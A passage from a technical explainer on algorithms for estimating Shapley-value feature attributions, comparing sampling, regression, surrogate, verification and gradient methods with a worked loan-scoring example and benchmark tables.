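Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it allows for contributions anywhere between −1 and 1. When the variance is known, Maleki and colleagues instead use Chebyshev's inequality, which requires σ²/(δε²) orders for one feature. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and we divide the 5 percent risk equally among 20 features, keeping each error within 0.05 requires 1,600 orders instead of 5,300.

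### Absolute and relative error

Hoeffding's bound limits absolute error, while Arenas and colleagues rule out only guarantees of relative error. The bound therefore holds even for the approval policies whose SHAP values have no FPRAS.

Estimating a Shapley value φ to within 10 percent requires ε = 0.1φ, so the number of orders grows as 1/φ². With 20 features, estimating a value of 0.5 takes 5,300 orders and a value of 0.001 takes 1.3 billion. For the value of 2^−411 in the clique construction, the formula gives more than 2^822 orders.

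A value that small makes no difference to an applicant, but relative error matters for modest scores. An error of 0.05 hardly changes a score of 0.5 but can reverse the sign of a score of 0.02.

### Reversed orders

A simple change often makes permutation sampling much more accurate. After each random order, we also use the same order backwards. In the loan example, this gives the exact answer after one pair:

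| Order | I adds | D adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, H | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| H, D, I | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **10** |

The other two pairs of orders also give exactly 30, 30 and 10. Income and debt together add 20 points beyond their separate effects, and these points are credited to whichever of the two is added later. Reversing the order credits them to the other feature, so on average each gets half, which is its Shapley share. The same happens with the 20 extra points from debt and history.

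This works perfectly only because the example has no three-way interaction. Suppose all three features together earned another 30 points, raising the full score to 110. The last feature to arrive would receive all 30, so over the pair I, D, H and H, D, I, income and history would each get 15 and debt nothing. The estimates for income, debt and history would be 45, 30 and 25, but the Shapley values would be 40, 40 and 20. Averaging over more pairs would remove this error.

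Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general explanation. They split the value function into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. If feature i joins coalition S in one order, then in the reverse order it joins the features that came after it. The average of its two contributions is exactly v_odd(S ∪ {i}) − v_odd(S), so the even part cancels and adds no noise. In the loan table, the odd part is −35 plus 30 for income, 30 for debt and 10 for history, so every order paired with its reverse gives the same answer.

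With M orders in reversed pairs, the variance of an estimate is (σ²/M)(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between a feature's contributions in an order and its reverse. In the loan example, ρ is −1 for income, so the variance of its estimate is zero. A positive correlation would make reversed pairs less accurate than independent orders, but this seems uncommon in practice. Mitchell and colleagues compared five existing sampling schemes on boosted-tree models for six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features, measuring errors against exact values from TreeSHAP. Reversed pairs were the most accurate on all six datasets.

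They also extended the idea from pairs to larger batches by representing each order as a point on a sphere, with its reverse at the opposite point. Each batch consists of points in perpendicular directions and their opposites, which gives 38 well-spread orders for 20 features. Given enough samples, these batches beat reversed pairs on all six datasets. A more elaborate method, which picks each new order to be as different as possible from those already chosen, did well with few features but took up to 242 seconds to generate 1,000 orders of 200 features.

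### Sampling by coalition size

A feature's contribution often depends on how many others are already present. *Stratified sampling* estimates the average contribution separately for each coalition size and then averages over the sizes, so differences between sizes no longer add to the error. In the loan example, debt always adds 10 points if it arrives first, 30 if second and 50 if third. One sample at each position gives its exact Shapley value of 30, whereas its contribution in a single random order has a standard deviation of about 16.

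Maleki and colleagues analysed how to divide samples among coalition sizes when a coalition's value grows at most in proportion to its size. A feature's contribution can then vary more when it joins a larger coalition, so larger coalitions should get more samples. With 20 features, their rule takes about seven times as many samples for coalitions of 19 features as for the empty coalition.

The drawback is that n features and n sizes require n² separate averages. The version that Mitchell and colleagues tested needs at least 2n² sampled contributions to start, which is 22,898 for their dataset with 107 features. They left the method out of the comparison on their two largest datasets.

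### Reusing every evaluation

Permutation sampling uses most coalition values for only two features, the one just added and the one added next. We can use each value for every feature by writing the Shapley value as the difference between two weighted averages, one over coalitions that contain the feature and one over coalitions that do not. For income in the loan table, these averages are 51.7 and 21.7, so its Shapley value is 30. The value of "income and debt" belongs in the first average for income and for debt, and in the second for history, so a single evaluation can update the estimates for all three features.

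This is the *maximum sample reuse* (MSR) principle. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) credits the name to Wang and Jia's work on the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition equal weight. Shapley weights depend on coalition size, so a plain average over random coalitions would be a biased estimate of the Shapley value.

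Kolpaczki and colleagues' SVARM algorithm solves this by alternating between two ways of drawing a coalition. The first chooses size s with probability proportional to 1/s, and the result updates the first average for every member. The second chooses size s with probability proportional to 1/(n − s), and the result updates the second average for every non-member. These probabilities ensure that each feature's averages use coalitions in the proportions the Shapley formula requires. With 20 features, each evaluation updates between five and six of them on average. Stratified SVARM keeps a separate pair of averages for each coalition size, so every evaluation can update all 20 features.

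For a fixed number of evaluations, the variance bound for permutation sampling grows in proportion to n, while the bounds for both SVARM algorithms grow only with log n. However, the bound for permutation sampling depends on how much a feature's contributions vary, while the SVARM bounds depend on how much the coalition values vary. Suppose one feature always adds 1 point and another always adds 100. Permutation sampling gives the first feature's Shapley value exactly after a single order. SVARM estimates it as the difference between two averages, both of which move by many points depending on how often the second feature was present in the sampled coalitions.

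Stratification reduces this problem because coalitions of the same size tend to have similar values. Kolpaczki and colleagues tested their methods on a sentiment model, an image classifier and an income model, each with 14 features. A version of Stratified SVARM that never draws the same coalition twice was about as accurate as KernelSHAP, a regression method, and both were much more accurate than the other methods tested. Plain SVARM did worse than permutation sampling on six of the eight tasks in Fumagalli and colleagues' benchmark.

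All of these methods fix their sampling probabilities in advance. *ShapleIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each coalition based on what remains most uncertain after the previous results. Choosing takes extra computation, so it is worthwhile when the evaluations themselves take a lot of computation, for example when each one requires retraining the model.

### When to stop

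The spread of the sampled contributions shows how uncertain an estimate is. If income's contributions have a sample standard deviation of 10 after 400 orders, the standard error is 0.5 and an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1 point. When each order is paired with its reverse, the two contributions in a pair are not independent, so *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) averages each pair and computes the variance of those averages.

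Maleki and colleagues object that such intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which is exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. With finitely many samples, the intervals can mislead when a feature's contributions are rare but large. Suppose a model gives 100 points to anyone who meets at least one of 100 criteria, and an applicant meets them all. The first criterion added in any order contributes 100 points and the others contribute nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1. If we sample 100 random orders, there is a 37 percent chance that a particular criterion never comes first, in which case its estimate is zero with a confidence interval of zero width. Hoeffding's bound avoids this mistake because it uses the possible range of contributions instead of the observed spread.

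Some researchers stop sampling when the estimates appear to settle. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) stops once the change between successive checkpoints visibly flattens out. This can make an estimate look more accurate than it is, because each new batch has less effect on the running average as the sample grows. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a checkpoint every 100 orders, the typical change between checkpoints after 10,000 orders is 0.01 points, while the typical error is still 0.1 points.

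Another check is to repeat the calculation with new random numbers. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), for example, counts how often each variable takes each rank over 10 runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeated the calculation for four datasets and five kinds of model, and found that the top features often changed. In one case, a model trained on the German Credit data denied a loan with high confidence. For the same model and application, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in another.

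Sampling more coalitions would not have removed most of this instability. In the KernelSHAP tests, each run drew 100 new background rows and used up to 1,024 coalitions. That covers every coalition for the three datasets with 8 to 10 features, so the disagreement between runs of the same model came from the background rows. Repeated runs also cannot reveal a bias they all share. When Hwang and colleagues replaced random rows with cluster centres, the runs agreed more closely, but the resulting explanations could be far from those computed with the full background data.

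### Testing the ranking

An applicant may care more about whether income ranks first than whether its score is 10 or 11. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the ranking directly. Their procedure compares the top feature with every lower one, adjusting for having chosen that feature after seeing the estimates. If the top feature passes, the procedure tests the second in the same way, and so on until one fails.

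The number of samples per feature needed to separate features i and j at 95 percent confidence is roughly

$$m\approx\frac{1.96^2\,(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)}{(\phi_i-\phi_j)^2}$$

If both standard deviations are 10, ranking two features whose scores differ by 1 point takes about 770 samples, and a difference of 0.1 takes about 77,000. In the loan example, income and debt both have a score of 30, so no amount of sampling can rank them.

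Goldwasser and Hooker explained neural network predictions on five datasets, using 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. For more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs, the test at the 5 percent level could not confirm even the top feature. The median number of confirmed ranks was one, rising to two when they allowed a 20 percent error rate.

Sampling and testing repeatedly until the ranking passes makes a false pass more likely, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that address this. SPRT-SHAP requires stronger evidence, so its test is valid whenever sampling stops. StableSHAP discards the samples for an ambiguous pair and draws new ones, and the formula above sets how many. The table gives the highest error rate on any input, with a target of at most 10 percent.

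| Algorithm | Top two, in order | Top five, in order | Top five, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableSHAP | 0–8% across datasets | 4–10% | 4–10% |
| SPRT-SHAP | 0% on four datasets, unfinished on one | unfinished on all five | 0% |

SPRT-SHAP made fewer mistakes but often ran out of samples before it could confirm an order. StableSHAP met the target in every case, but its theoretical guarantee looks less secure. Each test uses fresh samples, which makes it independent of the last, but a near tie tested over several rounds has several chances to pass by luck.

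StableSHAP also saves work by concentrating on features whose estimated Shapley values are close. For one person in the Adult income data, marital status led by such a wide margin that it needed only the initial 100 samples. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) uses a similar strategy, favouring pairs in which a feature outside the current top k might rank above one inside it.

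## Estimating Shapley values by regression, and how the estimators compare

Permutation sampling estimates each Shapley value as an average, but we can also estimate Shapley values by fitting a formula to the coalition values. The formula gives each feature a fixed number of points and predicts a coalition's value by adding up the points of its features. If features interact, no choice of points fits every coalition's value. But if we weight the coalitions correctly, the best-fitting points are exactly the Shapley values. We can therefore estimate all the Shapley values together by fitting the formula to a sample of coalitions.

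### Shapley values as a weighted fit

The exact values solve this problem:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\ne N}w(|S|)\Big[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

$$w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

Lundberg and Lee multiply these weights by n − 1, which doesn't change the solution. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions have the largest weights. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has about 49,000 times the weight of a coalition of ten. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the fit must match both exactly, which the constraint ensures.

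With three features, the other six coalitions all have weight 1/6. For the loan table, the Shapley values of 30 for income, 30 for debt and 10 for history give this fit:

| Features present | Score | Fitted score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| D | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| H | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| I, D | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| I, H | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| D, H | 40 | 50 | −10 |

The squared differences add up to 1,200, and no other division of the 70 points gives a smaller total. For example, dividing them into 20, 40 and 10 gives 1,600.

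To see why the weights work, compare two features i and j. At the minimum, the derivative conditions for i and j both hold, and subtracting one from the other cancels every coalition that contains both features. This leaves a sum over coalitions T that contain neither, where t is the size of T:

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{T}\frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\right]$$

Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives the same expression. The fitted points and the Shapley values therefore have the same differences and the same total, so they are identical. For income and history in the loan table, this expression gives ½(30 − 10) + ½(60 − 40) = 20, which is the difference between 30 and 10.

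Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues credit the theorem to Charnes and colleagues, who published it in 1988. Lundberg and Lee arrived at it by starting from LIME, an earlier explanation method that also fits a linear formula to a model's outputs but chooses its weights by rule of thumb. They showed that LIME's weights do not produce Shapley values and derived the weights that do.

### KernelSHAP

Solving the full problem requires every coalition value, so Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP solves it on a sample:

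1. Evaluate the empty and full coalitions.
2. Draw a size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), then draw a random coalition of that size. Repeat this m times.
3. Evaluate v for each coalition drawn.
4. Find the attributions that minimize the sum of squared differences over the sample, subject to the constraint on their total.

Step 2 draws each coalition with probability proportional to its weight, so step 4 can weight all the draws equally. Solving the least-squares problem takes about mn² operations. With 60 features and 6,000 coalitions, that is about 22 million operations, which take a computer a fraction of a second. Evaluating the coalitions usually takes much longer.

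Each evaluation contributes to every attribution, as in SVARM, but regression works better when the features' contributions differ greatly in size. If one feature always adds 1 point and another always adds 100, KernelSHAP recovers both values exactly, provided the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients. Its accuracy depends on how closely a sum of individual feature contributions can match the coalition values.

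KernelSHAP's estimates have a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows to include every coalition. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed an unbiased version but found it less accurate than the original.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes two refinements in the SHAP library's implementation. Whenever the library draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, the coalition of all the other features. And if the budget is large enough to cover all coalitions of a given size, it evaluates each of them once instead of drawing at random. With 20 features and 1,000 random draws, about 297 draws would fall on the 40 coalitions of size 1 or 19, so most would be repeats. Evaluating those 40 once each leaves more of the budget for other sizes.

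### Why pairs help, and when they don't

*Paired sampling* draws each coalition together with its complement, which is the regression counterpart of using an order and its reverse. In the loan table, income alone scores 30, and debt and history together score 40. The attributions of these two groups must add up to 70, and the best fit to this pair makes them differ by 30 − 40 = −10, so income receives 30. Similarly, comparing debt alone with income and history together gives debt 30, which leaves 10 for history. These four evaluations, plus those of the empty and full coalitions, give the exact answer.

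Four evaluations chosen without pairing can give worse estimates. For example, fitting the coalitions "I", "D", "I, D" and "I, H" gives 20 for income, 30 for debt and 20 for history. In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing reduced the error by a factor of about four or more at every sample size.

Pairing does not always help, because it halves the number of independent draws for a given budget. If v(N∖S) = −v(S) for every coalition S, evaluating the complement adds no information. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give an exact condition for a family of unbiased estimators that includes unbiased KernelSHAP. Pairing reduces their mean squared error whenever v(S) × v(N∖S) is positive on average, as it is for a model whose output is always positive. If the average is sufficiently negative, pairing increases the error. The paper's experiments agreed with this prediction.

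### LeverageSHAP

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a reasonable guess, but Musco and Witter derive better ones from *leverage scores*, which measure how much each data point can influence a linear fit. Computing a separate score for each of the 2^n coalitions would take too long, but they prove that the score of a coalition of size s is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of that size. LeverageSHAP therefore draws every size with equal probability and reweights the sampled coalitions to match the original problem. With 20 features, KernelSHAP draws a coalition of size 1 or 19 about 30 percent of the time and one of size 10 less than 3 percent, while LeverageSHAP draws each size about 5 percent of the time.

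Standard theory about leverage scores then gives a guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the fit is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible if the number of evaluations is on the order of

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

This also limits the error in the attributions:

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$$

γ is the ratio of what the best linear fit misses to what it captures beyond an equal split of the total. If a model's features never interact, γ is zero and the estimates are exact. In the loan table, γ is 2.25. If γ is 1 and ε is 0.01, the error is at most 10 percent of the attributions, with both measured as the square root of a sum of squares.

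The theorem mainly shows that the required budget grows only slightly faster than the number of features. It is less useful for choosing a budget: with 60 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 120,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The guarantee is consistent with Arenas and colleagues' proof that relative approximation is hard, because it measures the error against the whole list of attributions, not each one, and because γ can be very large.

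Musco and Witter tested the methods on tree models, for which TreeSHAP computes the true Shapley values. The table shows the mean relative squared error for four of their eight datasets at ten evaluations per feature. Relative squared error is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true values.

| Dataset | KernelSHAP | SHAP library's version | LeverageSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
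| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Taking square roots puts the errors on Communities at about 34, 15 and 12 percent of the attributions. On average across the datasets, LeverageSHAP's error was about half that of the library's version. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP came from refinements that the library already had.

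### Adding interactions to the fit

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extend the linear formula with terms for groups of features. A term for income and debt, for example, adds points only when both are present. The loan table then has an exact formula, in which each letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise:

$$v=10+20I+10D+20ID+20DH$$

PolySHAP recovers the Shapley values by dividing each interaction's points equally among the features in it. Income receives 20 + 10 = 30 points, debt 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, and history 10. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that the result is exact when the fit uses all coalitions, whichever interactions the formula includes. Adding interaction terms therefore cannot cause an error that persists as the sample grows, and it can make estimates from a limited sample more accurate.

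The drawback is the number of coefficients, since with 60 features, groups of three add 34,220 to those for the pairs. The regression needs more evaluations than coefficients, and the time to solve it grows with the square of the number of coefficients. To reduce that number, PolySHAP can include only some of the interactions of a given size.

In tests on 15 explanation tasks, adding two-feature interactions to the regression improved the estimates with ordinary sampling but made no difference with paired sampling. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that, given the same pairs of coalitions, KernelSHAP always produces exactly the same Shapley estimates as a fit with every two-feature interaction, provided there are enough evaluations for the larger fit. KernelSHAP itself can run with far fewer evaluations. PolySHAP therefore improves on paired KernelSHAP only if it includes interactions among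 at least three features. With these interactions, it was the most accurate method on five tabular datasets with up to 30 features, but the gains were modest with 60 or more features, because the evaluation budget allowed only a few of them.

### Imitating the value function with trees

Decision trees can represent interactions without a separate term for each one. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) train a tree ensemble to predict a coalition's value from the features present. This *surrogate* approximates the value function for one applicant, and TreeSHAP can compute the surrogate's Shapley values quickly.

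A surrogate's Shapley values may still be wrong, and for trees the error can persist even with every coalition in the training data. Witter, Liu and Musco's RegressionMSR corrects for this using linearity. If g is the surrogate, then

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(v-g)$$

TreeSHAP computes the first term, and random sampling estimates the second. Suppose a surrogate for the loan table misses the 20 extra points that debt and history add together. The surrogate's Shapley values are 30 for income, 20 for debt and 0 for history. The difference v − g is 20 when both debt and history are present and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley values are 0, 10 and 10. Adding the two lists gives 30, 30 and 10. A more accurate surrogate makes v − g smaller, which reduces the noise in the sampled correction.

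The correction makes the result exact once the sample covers every coalition, but it leaves some bias in smaller samples. If the same coalitions train the trees and supply the correction, the trees have already fitted them closely, so the remaining errors are too small and the estimate stays too close to the surrogate's values. To avoid this, *cross-fitting* splits the coalitions into groups. For each group, it trains a surrogate on the other groups and computes the correction from the held-out group. Averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate.

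If the surrogate is linear and fitted without cross-fitting, the correction is always zero and the method is identical to LeverageSHAP. With tree surrogates, Witter, Liu and Musco report errors up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. But trees need enough examples to learn from, and KernelSHAP was more accurate with small budgets.

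### OddSHAP

Dividing the value function into odd and even parts, as Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues do, also explains why paired sampling makes two-feature interactions unnecessary. They prove that pairing splits the regression into two separate problems, one for each part. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, so errors in the even fit cannot affect them.

Writing the value function in the Fourier basis shows which interactions belong to the even part and which to the odd part. The basis has a term for each group of features, equal to +1 if the coalition contains an even number of the group's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. For the group "income and debt", the term is +1 when both or neither are present and −1 when exactly one is. Replacing the coalition with its complement leaves this term unchanged, so it belongs to the even part. The same is true of every group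 with an even number of members, while the term for a group with an odd number changes sign and so belongs to the odd part. Adding pairs to a linear fit therefore changes only the even part, as does adding groups of four to a fit that already includes groups of three.

Their OddSHAP algorithm uses this to choose a small set of useful interactions:

1. Draw coalitions in complementary pairs and evaluate them.
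2. Train a tree ensemble on the results and find its largest Fourier terms for groups with an odd number of members.
3. Fit a regression with one term per feature plus those interactions, and compute its Shapley values.

By default, OddSHAP's regression has one term for every ten evaluations. With 60 features and 5,521 evaluations, it can include 493 interactions, compared with 34,220 possible groups of three features. If there are fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the tree ensemble's Shapley values without a correction.

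### How the estimators compare

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight datasets, explaining 30 predictions from each. One task explains DistilBERT, a language model that classifies film reviews, and another explains ViT16, an image classifier that treats each picture as 16 patches. The other six explain tree ensembles. The table shows mean squared errors in millionths at a budget of about 100 evaluations per feature. FFD-RD evaluates a fixed, balanced set of coalitions and assumes that interactions involve at most four features.

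| Dataset (features) | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | PolySHAP, groups of three | RegressionMSR | FFD-RD | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (14) | 620 | 77 | 80 | **31** | 1,600 | 46 |
| Estate (15) | 5,300 | 340 | **0.32** | 13 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| ViT16 (16) | 120 | 35 | 38 | **10** | 530 | 13 |
| Cancer (30) | 110 | 32 | 40 | 300 | **0.64** | 4.2 |
| IL60 (60) | 130 | 26 | – | 9.7 | – | **1.6** |
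| CG60 (60) | 140 | 25 | – | 76 | – | **6.2** |
| NHANES (79) | 3,500 | 620 | – | 240 | – | **58** |
| Crime (101) | 2,700,000 | 750,000 | – | 560,000 | – | **130,000** |
| **Average rank** | 5.62 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 5.75 | **1.50** |

OddSHAP came second on each of the four smaller tasks and first on each of the four larger ones. On NHANES, its typical error was about 0.008, compared with 0.06 for permutation sampling. The mean squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the budget, so it would need about 60 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP on NHANES.

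PolySHAP was the most accurate method on Estate, but slightly less accurate than plain LeverageSHAP on the other three datasets with PolySHAP results. RegressionMSR was the most accurate on both neural networks but less accurate than permutation sampling on Cancer. FFD-RD was the most accurate on Cancer and very inaccurate on the neural networks, probably because they often contain interactions among five or more features. FFD-RD also requires a number of coalitions that grows with the square of the number of features. At those larger budgets, it was more accurate than OddSHAP on the two datasets with 60 features.

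SVARM and MSR, which average coalition values directly, had average ranks of 6.75 and 7.75, compared with 5.00 for the tree surrogate without a correction. The correction reduced the surrogate's error on every dataset, from 360 to 31 millionths on DistilBERT and from 290 to 76 millionths on CG60.

OddSHAP's advantage depends on the budget. Below ten evaluations per feature, it is an uncorrected tree surrogate, and its accuracy was similar to that of RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP. At 10,000 evaluations, LeverageSHAP's error was at least 6 times OddSHAP's on the datasets reported, and 62 times on Cancer. Including too many interactions raised OddSHAP's error again through overfitting. Its own running time grows with the cube of the budget at the default settings, so Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when the budget is large.

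These results are more informative about tree models than about neural networks. Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact Shapley values, which TreeSHAP can compute for a tree ensemble with 101 features. For the two neural networks, the benchmark had to evaluate every coalition, which limited it to small tasks. Estimators that use trees may also do better when the model they approximate is itself made of trees.

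### When each evaluation is expensive

Running 100 evaluations per feature is realistic if each takes milliseconds, but not if each requires retraining the model, which can take minutes or hours.

Rundel and colleagues designed ShaplEIG for such cases. It models the value function with a Gaussian process, which predicts every coalition's value and the uncertainty of each prediction. The model assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values, and it learns from the data how much each feature matters to that similarity. Because Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, the Gaussian process also gives their uncertainty. At each step, ShaplEIG evaluates the candidate coalition that is calculated to most reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together.

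A linear surrogate with a fixed noise level could not adapt in this way, because its uncertainty depends only on which coalitions it has seen, not on their values. Targeting the Shapley values themselves also matters. When Rundel and colleagues always chose the coalition with the most uncertain value, the results were often worse than when they chose at random.

ShaplEIG was tested on 15 tasks with 8 to 101 features or other inputs, using at most 512 evaluations. It was at least as accurate as KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP, permutation sampling and RegressionMSR, except over short ranges of the evaluation budget. Of these four methods, only RegressionMSR sometimes came close to its accuracy.

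The calculations between evaluations took up to about 2 minutes with 16 features and 25 minutes with around 100. At 2 minutes each, 512 steps would take 17 hours. If the model takes a millisecond per coalition, evaluating all 65,536 coalitions of 16 features would take about a minute and give the exact answer.

Li, Yu and Low's Adalina is an adaptive method that needs far fewer computing resources. Adding a constant to every coalition value leaves the Shapley values unchanged but affects the noise in some estimators. Adalina subtracts a running average of the coalition values, which is close to the best constant. It stores only a few numbers per feature and was tested with up to 3,072 features. For Shapley values, however, unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes significantly more accurate.

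### Guaranteed bounds for neural networks

None of these estimators can guarantee that a particular estimate is within a useful distance of the true Shapley value. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) provides such guarantees for neural networks with an algorithm called VeriSHAP. The algorithm uses techniques from neural network verification, the study of how to prove statements about a network's output over a whole range of inputs.

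VeriSHAP works with groups of coalitions. Each group fixes some features as present and others as absent, and leaves the rest free. To bound the network's output over a group, it lets each free feature take any value between the applicant's value and the background value. It then calculates the possible range of each layer's output from the range of the layer before. The true values always lie within the resulting bounds, but the bounds may be too wide because they also cover inputs that match no coalition.

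A group's bounds contribute to a feature's Shapley value in proportion to the group's total Shapley weight. For a group that fixes s of the other features, r of them as present, that weight is

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

The algorithm can therefore add up the bounds without listing the coalitions. If the result is too wide, it picks a group with a large weight and a wide range, splits it by whether one of the free features is present, and calculates new bounds for each half.

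In the loan table, income adds between 20 and 40 points to every coalition. If VeriSHAP found those bounds, it would start by bounding income's Shapley value between 20 and 40. Splitting on debt gives two groups of coalitions, each with weight 1/2. Income adds 20 points to each coalition without low debt and 40 points to each coalition with it, so its Shapley value is exactly ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30. The algorithm can stop after one split because history does not affect income's contribution.

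With 60 features, VeriSHAP may still need an exponential number of splits. It finishes early if the network behaves almost linearly within large groups. Boetius and colleagues tested it on networks trained on tabular datasets, with 100 background rows and a ten-minute limit. These are median times for three of the datasets. "Within 10%" means that the midpoint of the bounds differs from the true Shapley value by at most 10 percent of the network's output.

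| Dataset | Coalitions | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 2^25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast Cancer | 2^30 | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Sonar | 2^60 | 13 s | – | – |

VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2^25 coalitions, or about 34 million. The SHAP library's program for evaluating every coalition was faster up to 2^20 coalitions, but ran out of GPU memory on larger problems. A bound of 10 percent can still be too loose to be useful. If the network's output is 80, the true value may be 8 points above or below the midpoint, so an attribution estimated at 5 could be negative.

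VeriSHAP's success depends on the network as well as the number of coalitions. It could not find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features (Hepatitis, Lung Cancer and Online News), but it found exact values in 34 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 squares, giving 2^64 coalitions. The method used a single blank baseline there, and the network's output was constant over many coalitions. The type of activation also matters. For the Mushroom dataset, finding exact values took 25 seconds for a network with ReLU activations, which are piecewise linear, and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh activations.

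A single run of KernelSHAP or RegressionMSR is much faster than VeriSHAP, but doesn't show how large its error is. On Mushroom, Default and Auto, both estimators ran out of memory before matching VeriSHAP's accuracy. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times at the largest possible sample size, to see how much its estimates varied, took 346 seconds on Mushroom, while VeriSHAP found the exact values in 25 seconds.

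VeriSHAP's exact values also let researchers test estimators on neural networks that are too large to evaluate on every coalition. LeverageSHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP. RegressionMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets, so its strong results on tree ensembles may not carry over to neural networks.

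## Faster attributions from gradients, learned explainers and feature groups

The best estimators in the last section needed about a hundred coalitions per feature. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 50,176 features, so one explanation would take about five million model runs. We can reduce the runs per explanation by using the network's gradients, training an explainer once and reusing it for many inputs, or dividing the input into fewer features.

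### Passing contributions back through a network

Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP in the paper that introduced SHAP. It runs the network on the instance and on a background row, records how much each neuron's output differs between the two runs, and then works backwards from the output. At a weighted sum, it assigns each input the part of the change that input contributed. At a nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, it uses a multiplier, the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. Multiplying along each path back to a feature and adding up the results gives the feature's score. DeepSHAP averages these scores over the background rows, so its target is interventional SHAP.

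Each step uses the exact baseline Shapley values of one small component, but chaining them doesn't generally give exact values for the whole network. The result is exact if every nonlinear neuron depends on only one feature. When a nonlinear neuron depends on several, DeepSHAP divides the change in the neuron's output in proportion to each feature's part of the input, without computing what the neuron would output for other coalitions.

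Suppose a bank sets a loan limit, in thousands of pounds, with a small network:

$$\text{limit}=\max\big(0,\ \max(0,\ \text{income}-10)-\text{debt}\big)$$

An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 gets a limit of 30. The reference row has no income, no debt and a limit of 0. The inner step turns a change of 50 in income into a change of 40, so the multiplier for income is 0.8. The outer step's input and output both change by 30, so its multiplier is 1. DeepSHAP therefore attributes 50 × 0.8 × 1 = 40 to income and −10 to debt. The Shapley values are 35 for income and −5 for debt, because debt lowers the limit by 10 if income is present and by 0 if income is absent.

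For debts of zero or more, max(0, income − 10 − debt) gives the same limit with only one nonlinear step. The step's input now changes by 40 and its output by 30, so DeepSHAP attributes 37.5 to income and −7.5 to debt. DeepSHAP lacks what Sarpong and Commey call implementation invariance, the property that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions.

### Expected gradients

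A gradient measures how fast the output changes with each feature, and a network can compute it for all features at once for about the cost of a few runs. *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input to the instance and multiplies it by each feature's total change. *Expected gradients* also averages over background rows. With z a random background row and t a random number between 0 and 1,

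$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{z,t}\left[(x_i-z_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(z+t(x-z)\big)\right]$$

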